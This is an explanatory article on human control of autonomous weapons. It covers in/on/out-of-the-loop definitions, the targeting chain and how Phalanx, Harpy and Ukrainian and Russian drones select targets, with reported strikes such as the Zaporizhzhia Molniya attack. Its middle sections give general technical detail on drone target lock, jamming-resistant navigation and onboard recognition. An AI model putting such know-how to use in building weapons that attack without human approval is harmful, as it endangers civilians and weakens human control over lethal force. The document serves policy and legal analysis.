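# Human control of autonomous weapons: humans in, on and out of the loop, and how much initiative the weapons have

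## What do "in the loop", "on the loop" and "out of the loop" mean?

An autonomous weapon is one that can select targets and use force against them without further human intervention after a person activates it. Some of these weapons are old and crude. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), gives examples that include mines, the rapid-fire guns that protect ships from incoming missiles, and certain loitering munitions, which circle over an area until a target appears. Autonomous weapons may or may not use artificial intelligence.

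Most armies, governments and campaign groups in the debate over autonomous weapons sort weapons by the part a person plays in an attack. With a human *in the loop*, the weapon cannot attack a target until a person has selected or approved it. With a human *on the loop*, the weapon attacks by itself unless a human supervisor stops it. With the human *out of the loop*, the weapon attacks after activation without anyone approving the attack or being able to stop it in time.

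### The steps of an attack

An attack is a chain of separate jobs. US Air Force doctrine for unplanned targets lists six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The list grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff, who predicted that it would become possible to "find, fix or track, and target" anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

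- **Find:** sensors detect something that may be a target.
- **Fix:** sensors and analysts establish what it is, and where, precisely enough to hit it.
- **Track:** sensors keep hold of it as it moves. If they lose it, the work goes back to fixing, and sometimes to finding.
- **Target:** staff choose the effect they want and a weapon to produce it, check the rules of engagement and the no-strike list, estimate the harm to civilians, and obtain approval to engage.
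- **Engage:** staff confirm that the target is hostile and send the order, and the weapon's operator carries it out.
- **Assess:** sensors look at the result, so that commanders can judge whether to strike again.

The Air Force wrote this for people in an operations centre, but a machine can do any of the steps, and they can be divided among people and machines. A drone might find and track while a person does the targeting. For the ICRC, whether a weapon is autonomous depends on only two functions: selecting the target and applying force to it. A missile is not autonomous merely because it steers itself or locks on to a target that someone has already picked. Decision-support systems, which propose or rank targets for people but do not themselves attack, are not autonomous weapons either.

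Most of the law also applies at the targeting step. International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, gives three main duties to people who plan and order attacks. Under *distinction*, they may direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives, not at civilians or civilian objects. Under *proportionality*, they may not launch an attack if they should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. Under *precautions*, they must do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, including verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be wrong.

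### Where the loop comes from

In engineering, a control loop is a process in which the result of a machine's action affects what it does next. A thermostat measures the temperature, switches the boiler on or off, and measures again, without anyone having to be there.

In the 1970s Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) were looking for ways to work on the sea bed without sending divers. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people steer remote vehicles and mechanical arms at different degrees of automation. Sheridan's group distinguished direct remote control, in which a person guides every movement, from *supervisory control*, in which a computer runs the device for short periods while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes over or reprograms it. The group's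 drawing of supervisory control shows a circuit between sensors and motors that can run without a human, and a longer circuit that passes through a person. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, describe it as perhaps one of the earliest drawings to show such a loop.

An experimental arm at MIT could take a nut off a bolt after its operator pressed a button. It turned the nut, pulled, measured the resistance, and repeated this if the nut still held. The operator could take back control at once by pulling on the control stick or pressing a stop button, and so was what would later be called "on the loop".

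The military use of "loop" also comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who described combat as a repeated cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, the "OODA loop". Marra and McNeil (2013), in *Understanding “the Loop”*, explain machine autonomy through Boyd's cycle, and the American Security Project's *Hyperwar* uses it to sort weapons into the three positions. Sheridan's diagram shows how a person stays connected to a machine, while Boyd's cycle is about speed. In Boyd's account, the side that completes the cycle faster wins, and the person is the slow part of it.

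The definitions of the three categories that people still quote come from *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and a Harvard law clinic. An in-the-loop robot can select targets and deliver force only with a human command. An on-the-loop robot can do so under an operator who can override it, and an out-of-the-loop robot can do so without any human input or interaction. The group added its own rule that a weapon with someone nominally on the loop still counts as "fully autonomous" if the supervision is too limited to make a practical difference. It had reason to worry about that case, because the US Air Force was already predicting that people would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop and monitor the execution of decisions.

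### What the official definitions count

Official definitions mostly divide weapons into two categories, while the loop terms divide them into three. Under the US Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), a *semi-autonomous* weapon is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. An *autonomous* weapon can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. An *operator-supervised* autonomous weapon is an autonomous weapon designed to let operators intervene and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

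American policy therefore counts a weapon with a human on the loop as autonomous. The directive's 2012 version did too, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. The wording about damage requires less than a veto over every shot. A supervisor who shuts the weapon down after its first mistake might satisfy it, depending on how much damage counts as unacceptable.

A "semi-autonomous" weapon may detect, track and identify possible targets, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in, provided that the operator chooses the target. The category includes some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch. With these, the operator relies on procedure, firing at a place and time that make the seeker likely to find only the chosen targets. The operator may have no way to call such a missile back, but still counts as in the loop because they chose the targets before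 firing.

In this scheme, a particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a "specific target group", but a particular model of tank does not. So a missile fired at six tanks that the operator has just seen on a road is semi-autonomous, while the same missile, sent to hit any tank of that model in the valley, is autonomous. The seeker may work in exactly the same way in both cases, but the operator knew more at launch in the first.

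The ICRC defines autonomous weapons by how force is triggered. After a person activates the weapon, it applies force whenever information from its sensors matches a *target profile*, such as the shape, radar signature or speed of a type of military vehicle. The ICRC (2026) has since stressed that the user therefore cannot determine in advance exactly who or what the weapon will strike. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, while the American directive leaves them out of its scope.

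Otherwise the definitions are close. Sari (2026) sets them beside a formula from the chair of the United Nations expert group on these weapons, and all three turn on selecting and engaging without a person, as does the characterization on which that group agreed in September 2026. Some governments want the word "autonomous" to require more than that. The definitions fit the three positions roughly like this:

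| Position of the human | What the person can do | If the person does nothing | US term (2023) | Autonomous for the Red Cross? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Select or approve each target | No attack | Semi-autonomous | No |
| On the loop | Stop an attack | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous, operator-supervised | Yes |
| Out of the loop | Set limits before launch | The attack goes ahead | Autonomous | Yes |

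Not all sources use these labels the same way. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, uses "semi-autonomous" for weapons with a human *on* the loop, contrary to official American usage. A reader who sees the word in a news story therefore can't tell from the word alone whether a person approved the shot.

### One drone, three settings

A hypothetical drone has a camera, a warhead and enough fuel to fly for an hour over an area ten kilometres square. Its target profile describes a mobile missile launcher. The drone has a switch with three settings, and only the setting changes.

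With the switch at *in the loop*, the drone finds, fixes and tracks targets on its own. When something matches the profile, the operator's screen shows the picture, the position on a map and perhaps a score for how close the match is. The operator can compare this with other intelligence, look for people standing near the launcher, or wait. The drone attacks only after the operator presses "approve". If the radio link drops before then, the drone flies on and does not attack. After approval, the operator may still have a few seconds to break off the dive, if the designers provided for that and the link holds.

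With the operator *on the loop*, the screen may look the same except for a countdown. When it runs out, the drone attacks unless the operator has pressed "abort". The drone now attacks even if the operator is distracted or cannot decide. It also attacks if the link has failed, unless the designers made it hold its fire when it loses contact. The operator can still call off an attack before it lands, and can switch the drone off for the rest of the hour.

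When humans are *out of the loop*, they control the weapon only through the choices they make before launch. Someone picks the target profile, marks the area on a map, sets the time, and perhaps limits the drone to one strike. After launch, the operator may see nothing, or only video that arrives too late to act on. The operator does not know which launcher the drone will hit, if any, or what will be next to it at that moment, and cannot call off the attack.

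The quickest way to tell an approval from a veto is to check what happens when the operator stays silent. Wilson and colleagues apply much the same test to automated systems in general, asking whether the machine acts unless someone halts it or needs a positive instruction. The Department of Defense would class the imaginary drone as an autonomous weapon even on a day when the operator approved every shot, because its directive applies the rules for autonomous weapons to weapons with both kinds of mode.

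### Where the categories blur

A veto is useful only if there is time to use it. *Warfare* describes a sentry gun that fires at anything moving within a set area, and that a commander can turn on and off. The entry argues that the off switch does not put the commander on the loop, since the gun selects and engages targets by itself and people cannot monitor or react at anything like its speed. It concludes that on-the-loop and out-of-the-loop weapons generally differ in degree, not in kind. That seems right, and the difference is largely in how long the weapon takes from detection to firing, compared with how long a person needs to notice, understand and press the switch. The military analyst P. W. Singer, quoted by Human Rights Watch, put the time for an override at half a second for the American gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar shells.

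Sources disagree about ordinary weapons for this reason. The American Security Project uses the US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots at incoming missiles, as its example of a human on the loop. *Warfare* puts Phalanx out of the loop, with the sentry gun, and adds Israel's Iron Dome rocket interceptor. Human Rights Watch, though, says an Iron Dome operator has to give the command to fire, almost instantly, which on paper puts the operator firmly in the loop. Some of the confusion comes from weapons that have more than one mode. South Korea's SGR-1 border sentry needed a human command to fire when Human Rights Watch described it in 2012, but an engineering journal had also reported an automatic mode. It makes more sense to classify a weapon in a given setting than the weapon as such.

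Most autonomous weapons in service fall in this disputed range. According to the ICRC, human operators supervise almost all of them in real time and can intervene, and militaries have generally used them only against objects such as missiles, radars and warships.

Wilson and colleagues would go further and stop describing decisions as loops altogether. They are concerned with AI decision systems of every sort, in hospitals and public offices as well as armies. They argue that a system that produces decisions about people usually lacks the closed path found in Sheridan's machines, where information travels from the sensors to the person and instructions travel back to the motors. They also argue that "in the loop" is ambiguous. A person in a control loop is there to act, but a colleague kept "in the loop" is only kept informed. "Human in the loop" can therefore suggest that a person has control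 when they only receive information. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, after greenwashing.

The point about the loop's shape applies less to weapons. A drone has sensors, motors and, when the link works, a path back from the operator, and Wilson and colleagues accept that the loop suits robots. The point applies better to decision-support systems, which produce a list of proposed targets. The double meaning of "in the loop" matters for weapons too. An operator who watches a video feed but has no working way to abort is in the loop only in the sense of being kept informed. Part of the debate has since moved to "meaningful human control", the demand that people understand and influence an attack enough to be accountable for it. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues for that standard in the US Department of Defense. Wilson and colleagues advise asking who is involved, what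 they can see, when they can intervene, and whether intervening has any effect.

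## What does an autonomous weapon decide between activation and attack?

People write an autonomous weapon's target profile, but what matches it depends on what happens to be in the area. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the Red Cross, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) consider this the core problem because it leaves the user unsure what the weapon will attack, when and where.

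### From target profile to shot

More than one person would usually set the limits on the imaginary drone that hunts missile launchers. Engineers build the target profile, perhaps years before launch and in another country, while the unit that launches the drone sets the search area and time limit.

The drone then searches along a programmed route, but what passes in front of its camera depends on traffic, weather and what the enemy is doing that day. The drone detects something when a shape or a warm patch stands out from the background by more than a margin engineers chose.

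Weapons differ most in how they classify what they have detected. A simple one checks a few measurements, such as speed or radio frequency, against fixed limits. A drone with image recognition runs the picture through a neural network, a program trained on thousands of labelled images, which returns a score for each type of object it can recognise. People chose the images and labels, but nobody wrote the rule the network uses to recognise a launcher. Kramer (2026) points out in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* that the lack of a written rule lets such a system cope with situations its makers did not foresee, but also prevents anyone from fully predicting what it will do.

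Suppose a drone's software gives an object a score of 0.87 for "launcher". If the threshold is 0.8 the drone attacks, and if it is 0.9 the drone flies on. A person sets that threshold, and a lower one means fewer missed launchers but more attacks on lorries. The score measures how closely the object resembles the training images. It doesn't show whether the crew is trying to surrender or a bus has stopped alongside.

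If the score passes the threshold while the drone is still inside its area and time limit, the program fires without making any further choice.

### A ship's gun: Phalanx

Phalanx, a warship's last defence against missiles, is a 20-millimetre rotary cannon with its own search and tracking radars. The crew's main decision is whether to switch it to automatic.

From then on the computer discards any radar contact that is heading away from the ship, could not turn sharply enough to hit it, or is moving at a speed outside a set range, which the crew can adjust within limits. The gun fires at the remaining contacts. The tracking radar follows both the target and the stream of shells, and the computer uses the gap between them to correct the aim.

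So the engineers wrote the tests, the crew chose when to activate the weapon and set the speed limits, and the flight path of the incoming object then determined whether the weapon fired. None of the tests distinguishes friend from enemy. In June 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific, the Phalanx on the Japanese destroyer *Yugiri* shot down an American attack aircraft that was towing a practice target. Both crew members ejected and survived.

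The crude profile works as well as it does because the gun is on a warship on the open sea, where few things except weapons fly fast and straight at the ship and the crew usually knows about its own aircraft. Using the same tests beside a busy airport would be reckless.

### A munition that hunts radars: Harpy

The Israeli-made Harpy is a small unmanned aircraft with a warhead. According to CEPA, a think tank in Washington, it can circle over an area for up to nine hours, looking for radars that are transmitting, and attack one without human supervision. An operator selects the area and the range of radio frequencies in advance.

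The Harpy's target profile is a radio signal. If an air-defence crew switches on its radar in the sixth hour of the flight, at a frequency within the profile's frequency range, the crew has in effect met the last condition for an attack. The operator could not have identified that radar at launch, and it may not have been in the area then.

CEPA argues that the Harpy is not fully autonomous, because it cannot learn or change its mission's rules, and that its behaviour is therefore predictable. CEPA reserves "fully autonomous" for weapons that learn as they go, and wrote that it knew of none in use on the battlefield. By the American and Red Cross definitions, the Harpy is an autonomous weapon. CEPA's argument is more relevant to the question of initiative, but it doesn't distinguish between predicting the weapon's rule and predicting its effects. The Harpy's rule is entirely predictable,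 but its effects are less so because, as Boulanin and colleagues explain, even a fixed rule of the form "if x happens, do y" has consequences that depend on the circumstances when x happens. For example, a radar transmits on the same frequency whether it stands in an empty field or next to a block of flats. CEPA accepts that some risk to bystanders remains.

### A drone with target lock, as in Ukraine

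Most attack drones at the front in Ukraine are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies using live video from the drone's camera. Many now have what makers call last-mile targeting. While the video link still works, the pilot selects an object on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier. According to The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the drone then flies to that object even if the link fails, using a technique similar to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

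The software stores an image of the chosen object, finds the closest match in each new video frame, and steers towards it, so it can follow a moving target. The lock covers only the end of the flight. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* says this is the final several hundred metres, and McAuliffe, in *Lethal algorithms*, mentions a package that takes over for the last 500 metres. She also describes a case from November 2025 in which a Ukrainian drone lost its link and then hit a Russian tank that a person had picked.

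With target lock, the pilot chooses the target and the software chooses only the path to it. This is a semi-autonomous weapon with a human in the loop, even though nobody is in contact with it when it explodes. Ukraine's government describes its drones this way. *Smart weapons*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that Ukrainian forces use more than 70 systems with AI or computer vision, and that a human operator makes the final decision on choosing and engaging the target.

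A drone with simpler software can lose its lock on a target, because the software tracks a patch of pixels that changes when a vehicle drives into shadow or behind trees. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, sells a module for roughly $70 that recognises the object itself. Its founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told The Kyiv Independent that one brigade's hit rate had risen from 20% to 80% with the company's products. The figure is preliminary and comes from the seller, but an improvement is plausible. Keeping the lock also matters for human control, because a drone that loses it may hit something the pilot never chose.

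### Why jamming moves functions on board

A radio-controlled FPV drone needs one radio link to send video to its pilot and another to receive commands. An electronic-warfare unit near the target can jam either link, often in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs both. Target lock was a response to this problem. Ukraine pursued machine vision because drones were losing their signal before they reached their targets, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, which dates the growing effort on both sides to mid-2023 at the latest.

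Jamming also affects satellite navigation. Drones can instead navigate by comparing the roads and rivers below them with stored satellite pictures, a method that Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) describes for Ukraine's long-range drones. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored scenes in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons, notes. With both navigation and target lock, a person still chooses the target.

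The next function to move on board is finding the target. If the link fails before the pilot has found a target to lock onto, the drone must either give up or look for one itself. One expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to keep a reduced role, guiding the drone to the right area, where it searches for the target and identifies it. The drone is then an autonomous weapon. The same expert warned that on a flight of 200 kilometres, an error along the way could make the drone a danger to civilians or to its own side.

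Jamming is the strongest reason for this shift but not the only one. Kramer reports that drone pilots have become prime targets, and according to the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine is outnumbered about three to one in manpower. A drone that finds its own targets needs no pilot watching it, so one crew can launch many. Azhnyuk hopes that full autonomy would multiply the country's FPV force "by a factor of 100".

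An autonomous weapon can also fly a long distance to a target that a person has chosen. In a trial in western Ukraine, a reconnaissance drone photographed a parked car from every angle and sent the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find the car. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it recovered without the operators touching the controls. Such a system would extend the range of target lock from hundreds of metres to a hundred kilometres or more. A person would still choose the target, but the pictures used to choose it would get older during the flight.

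Computing power no longer looks like much of a barrier to full autonomy in small drones. Investigators have found Nvidia computers costing a few hundred dollars in Russian drones that appear to choose their own targets. The Kyiv Independent had earlier judged full autonomy well out of reach, partly because a small drone could not carry enough computing power. The Russian drones have wings and look like model aeroplanes, so they are not directly comparable to a small quadcopter.

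### The limits people set before launch

Boulanin and colleagues sort the measures that keep an autonomous weapon under human control into three groups: controls on the weapon's settings, controls on the environment, and supervision during the attack. The settings cover the types of target, where and how long the weapon operates, its effects, and ways to deactivate it or make it fail safely.

How long the user's judgement at launch stays valid depends on the type of target, because some objects are military by nature and others only by use. A warship or an incoming missile will still be a military objective in an hour. A bridge may not be, and a house stops being one when the enemy soldiers inside leave. The user can therefore rely on the original judgement for a while if the weapon's target profile is for warships, but needs to check it constantly if the profile is for bridges.

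Limits on how long and where an autonomous weapon can operate keep the user's knowledge of the situation from becoming outdated. Boulanin and colleagues note that hours, days, weeks or even months can pass between activation and the use of force. The longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels, the more the situation can change after a person last checked it.

Controls on the surroundings concern what is inside the area where the weapon may operate, whereas a limit on area sets the boundaries. The user might launch only where there are no civilians, or keep civilians out for as long as the weapon is active. This can be fairly easy at sea but may be impossible in a town.

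By these measures Phalanx is tightly bounded, because it covers a small space around the ship and has a narrow profile. The Harpy also has a narrow profile, but its nine hours are a long time on a battlefield. An image-recognition drone sent to look for vehicles in a city does poorly on almost every measure, however good its software.

The experts behind the SIPRI study disagreed about whether the limits are permanent. Some saw them as a stopgap, because better technology would let weapons handle more tasks and the user would need less control during an attack. Others held that the limits are permanent because the law requires a person to judge each attack in its context, whatever the machine can do. Both groups accepted all three kinds of control as the minimum in practice. Boulanin and colleagues doubt that settings alone will often be enough, and would require human supervision in all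 but the most static and predictable places. Whether a supervisor would have enough time to intervene is a separate problem.

The limits also have to hold after launch. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* quotes a list that the chair of the UN expert group drew up in April 2026. The list includes a defined perimeter, timely deactivation, and a requirement that the weapon be unable to significantly modify its own mission parameters.

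### Why the surroundings matter as much as the accuracy

A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on where a weapon operates. An area contains 10 real targets and 1,000 other objects that the sensors will examine, such as cars, tractors and sheds. The classifier detects 95% of the real targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects.

Suppose an area contains 10 real targets and 1,000 other objects, and a weapon's recognition system detects 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 1% of the other objects. On average, it flags 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 real targets and 1,000 × 0.01 = 10 other objects. If the weapon attacks everything flagged, slightly more than half of its attacks hit something other than a real target. In general, with *T* targets, *N* other objects, detection rate *d* and false-alarm rate *f*, the share of attacks that are wrong is *fN* / (*fN* + *dT*). Doubling the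 number of other objects therefore raises this share as much as doubling the false-alarm rate.

| Invented case | Real targets | Other objects | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True attacks | False attacks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 10 | 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 10 | 51% |
| Desert | 10 | 20 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 0.2 | 2% |
| Town | 10 | 10,000 | 95% | 1% | 9.5 | 100 | 91% |
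| Starting case, stricter threshold | 10 | 1,000 | 80% | 0.2% | 8 | 2 | 20% |
| Starting case, targets have left | 0 | 1,000 | 95% | 1% | 0 | 10 | 100% |

The weapon is identical in the desert and in the town, but the 2% its makers would accurately measure in a desert test would be no use to a commander in the town. Raising the threshold helps a good deal, but the weapon then lets two of the ten targets go, instead of about one every other time. In the last row, the enemy drives away between the planning and the launch, so every attack is a mistake even though the classifier performs exactly to specification.

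These calculations understate the risk of a false alarm because they assume that the weapon examines each object only once. A drone that circles for an hour sees the same tractor many times, from different angles and in different light. If each of ten looks carried an independent 1% risk, the chance of at least one false alarm would be almost 10%. Real errors are not independent, since a tractor that looks like a launcher from one side will probably look like one whenever the drone sees that side, so the true figure would lie between 1% and 10%. The added risk from repeated looks is still a reason to keep the duration short.

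Published figures for real systems rarely allow this calculation. Ukraine's defence ministry says its Avengers software, which analyses video from the front, detects 70% of the enemy equipment shown and takes 2.2 seconds per item. The ministry gives no false-alarm rate, so readers cannot work out how many attacks would go wrong if a weapon acted on the results. Some errors would remain even if detection improved. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told The Kyiv Independent that the software on Ukrainian drones could tell a tank from a human, but not a Russian soldier from a Ukrainian one or a soldier from a civilian.

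### Have such weapons attacked without human approval?

In their ordinary automatic mode, guns like Phalanx attack without a person approving each shot. The disputed cases concern newer weapons that pick out vehicles, buildings or people. Public information about these weapons often does not establish how far people were involved in a particular attack, as the Turkish outlet Anews noted in November 2026. A weapon that can select its own targets may still have been controlled by a pilot in that attack.

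The most often cited case is from Libya. A UN panel of experts reported that the Kargu-2, a Turkish drone that can hover and then dive on its target, may have autonomously attacked forces loyal to the commander Khalifa Haftar in 2020, during his failed siege of Tripoli. CEPA notes that the panel could produce no evidence that the drone had operated autonomously. The manufacturer, STM, said afterwards that the drone identifies and tracks targets by computer vision but needs an operator to engage them, and an engineer who had worked on it told CEPA's author the same in private. The company had an obvious interest in saying so, but the claim that this was the first autonomous attack on people remains unproven.

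The evidence is better for a Russian attack on Zaporizhzhia, in south-eastern Ukraine, on 6 July 2026. A Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station, hit a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. Citing Ukrainian officers, drone experts and the team that examined the wreckage, Kramer reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then chose the exact target, most likely propane tanks. Bondar described the attack as the first documented case of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians.

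Meduza, in *NYT* (2026), reports that the drones had cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator. The one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six, none of which was transmitting. Investigators found Nvidia Jetson Orin computers inside the drones. The data was unencrypted, so they could read the stored terrain images and the code, which listed the kinds of object the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

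The missing antennas and the radio silence are good evidence that nobody could steer or stop the drones, but a drone flying blindly to fixed coordinates would also need no antenna. The Nvidia computer doesn't prove that the drone chose its own target, since a drone can use one just to navigate. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) mentions that Ukraine's military intelligence found the same model of computer in a new Russian cruise missile. The claim that the drone chose its own target rests mainly on the code, which was examined by experts from Ukraine, a party to the war. Reporters saw the wreckage of two similar drones, and Nvidia confirmed the computers' identity from their photographs, but Meduza points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the article. Even so,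 the separate findings fit together, and the account is probably right.

If it is, a person chose the petrol station and the software chose where to strike within it. The headline on Kramer's article describes the drone as "guided entirely by AI", while McAuliffe speaks of partial autonomy. By the Red Cross definition, the drone was an autonomous weapon because a match with a target profile triggered the final attack. The American definition is harder to apply. Although nobody could call off the attack, which killed three people, the drone might qualify as semi-autonomous if the tanks at one particular station count as a "specific target group" that an operator selected.

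Other reports from the war have less evidence behind them. McAuliffe writes that Russia fielded a drone called the V2U in early 2025 that could select and engage targets after launch, and that versions from late 2025 had no communications hardware. This evidence again comes from Ukrainian analysis of recovered drones. She also mentions Ukrainian quadcopters that reportedly attacked autonomously near Bakhmut, but according to other reports they were following a program, so it is unclear whether they selected any targets. Some claims are too vague to classify. A Ukrainian brigade has described its Bumblebee drones as able to work with or without a pilot, according to LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), but that description also fits a drone that only keeps its lock on a target after losing its link to the pilot.

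Ukraine has acknowledged tests of its own. In *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026), Mykhailo Fedorov, who had just lost his post as defence minister, described a drone that chooses targets with no radio link to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it. He did not say what the drones had hit, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from the tests. The tests are hard to reconcile with the defence ministry's assurance that a human makes the final decision, unless the assurance covers only weapons in regular use. Fedorov strongly supports such weapons and said this drone was among the technologies he might work on in private business.

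Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, told the BBC that by December 2026 Russia was using drones with AI against Zaporizhzhia and Kyiv (UNN, *An expert explained how the Russians plan to gain an advantage*, 2026). Lee said the drones' automatic target recognition still made a significant number of errors, and that Russia planned to put AI into more of its drones and into cheap cruise missiles in 2027.

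## What is the argument that autonomous weapons lack initiative?

The drone that hit the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia probably chose where on the site to strike. It did not choose the city, the day or the war. Several writers and governments see every autonomous weapon in roughly this way, even with the human out of the loop. Their reasoning comes down to four steps:

1. An autonomous weapon acts only after a person activates it.
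2. It pursues an aim that it did not choose.
3. It can attack only what fits limits that it did not set, such as a target profile, an area and a time.
4. So it carries out a decision that people have made, and does not originate one.

The argument has no standard text, but Israel has come close to stating all of it. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) quotes a 2018 speech to the UN expert group by the Israeli delegate Maya Yaron. Yaron said that nobody should describe these weapons as "deciding" anything, because humans decide and the weapons are "decided upon". She said that machines that create or activate themselves belonged in science-fiction films. A year later, Israel (2019) added that human judgement enters at every stage of a weapon's life, from development and purchase to planning and deployment. That is true, but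 it is a low bar, because any weapon can be traced far enough back to a human decision.

Other writers make parts of the argument. According to *Warfare*, all weapons today are tools wielded by operators, but the order has changed from a physical gesture, such as pulling a trigger, to switching on a device that then selects and engages targets. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, write that a person who commits a war crime with an autonomous weapon has used it as a tool, because machines are not moral agents.

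The step about aims sometimes rests on a definition. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) adopts the philosopher Luciano Floridi's description of AI as an engineered system that works towards "human-defined objectives". Under this definition, no AI weapon can choose its own aim, but that follows only from how the word is used and is no evidence about what engineers could build.

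Few of these writers use the word "initiative". They talk about agency, choice or intent. The nearest official phrase is "ability to self-initiate", which the UN expert group included in its 2019 list of possible characteristics, separately from an ability to redefine goals. *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a post on the site of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), calls the idea of machines "initiating violence" abhorrent to almost everyone. The post is about starting an attack, while Israel was talking about where the decision comes from. A weapon can start an attack without being the source of the decision.

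### Three senses of initiative, and the Harpy

The Harpy, a radar-hunting munition, starts its own attacks. Its operator launches a search, which may end without an attack. It seems wrong to say that the operator started the attack at launch, without knowing there would be one, or that the enemy crew started it by switching on the radar, since they did not mean to begin an attack.

People chose the Harpy's goal when they built it to hunt radars. It cannot judge that a nearby command post matters more, or that its own side would rather leave a particular radar running and listen to its signals.

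An autonomous weapon also lacks moral agency, the capacity to weigh reasons for and against harming someone and to answer for the choice. Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a House of Lords committee, uses the Harpy as his example and notes that it apparently has no way to deactivate itself if people unexpectedly come close to the radar it is attacking. More broadly, he distinguishes sensing from judging. A camera can register a rifle-shaped object, but someone still has to judge who is carrying it and why. Enemark also points out that soldiers have sometimes spared an enemy whom the rules allowed them to kill, or disobeyed an order for the sake of a greater good, which a machine that only applies its rule cannot do.

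So the Harpy has initiative in the sense of starting an attack, and lacks it in the sense of choosing an aim. (Soldiers use the word in yet another way, for a subordinate who acts on a commander's intent when orders run out, which is the idea behind mission command. The Harpy can't do that either.)

### Why the same steps would fit a soldier

Every premise of the argument is also more or less true of a private soldier, yet nobody concludes that she has no initiative. She goes into action on someone else's order, she did not choose the aim of the war or of the patrol, and she may fire only within rules of engagement that other people wrote.

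In *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Lundgren and Wood (2026) describe a similar oddity. Armies like to think of themselves as systems made up of smaller systems, and on that view a human combatant would meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon system. Lundgren and Wood treat this as a flaw in the definition and restrict their own to machines.

The soldier is a bigger problem for the argument about initiative. Soldiers are given their orders, aims and limits by others, but they can see that an order no longer makes sense, and can question, interpret or refuse it. Outside control therefore does not by itself show a lack of initiative. The argument also needs the premise that the weapon cannot question its task or depart from it for a reason. This is plainly true of Phalanx and the Harpy. Phalanx, for example, does not assess why an incoming object is towing a target.

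### Machine autonomy and moral autonomy

In a 2013 passage that Lundgren and Wood quote, the military ethicist Heather Roff wrote that machine autonomy is merely the ability to act without anyone immediately directing the action, and that it is fundamentally different from the autonomy philosophers discuss. A lawnmower that finds its own way round a garden has machine autonomy but not the philosophical kind.

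Lundgren and Wood trace much of the confusion to different uses of the word "autonomous". Philosophers and lawyers use it for a "first mover" that can make genuine decisions, while engineers mean only that a system performs a task without direct oversight. Lundgren and Wood say that machines execute processes rather than make choices as people do. They cite the engineer Panos Antsaklis, for whom a system is always autonomous with respect to certain goals. In the engineers' sense, then, a system can be autonomous even if its goals come from outside. A weapon can therefore be fully autonomous by the American or Red Cross definition and still pursue only the goals people gave it.

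Lundgren and Wood are slightly inconsistent about how firm the line is between choosing and executing. They recommend treating autonomy as a sliding scale from simple mechanisms to full moral agents, but they also say it should be settled that machines never make decisions in a sense that matters to ethics or law. Elsewhere they write that machines have only executed processes "so far". If they mean that no machine could ever make such decisions, they need an argument, which they do not give (their subject is definitions). If they mean only the machines built up to now, their claim is an observation that later machines could overturn. The difference hardly matters for the weapons now in use.

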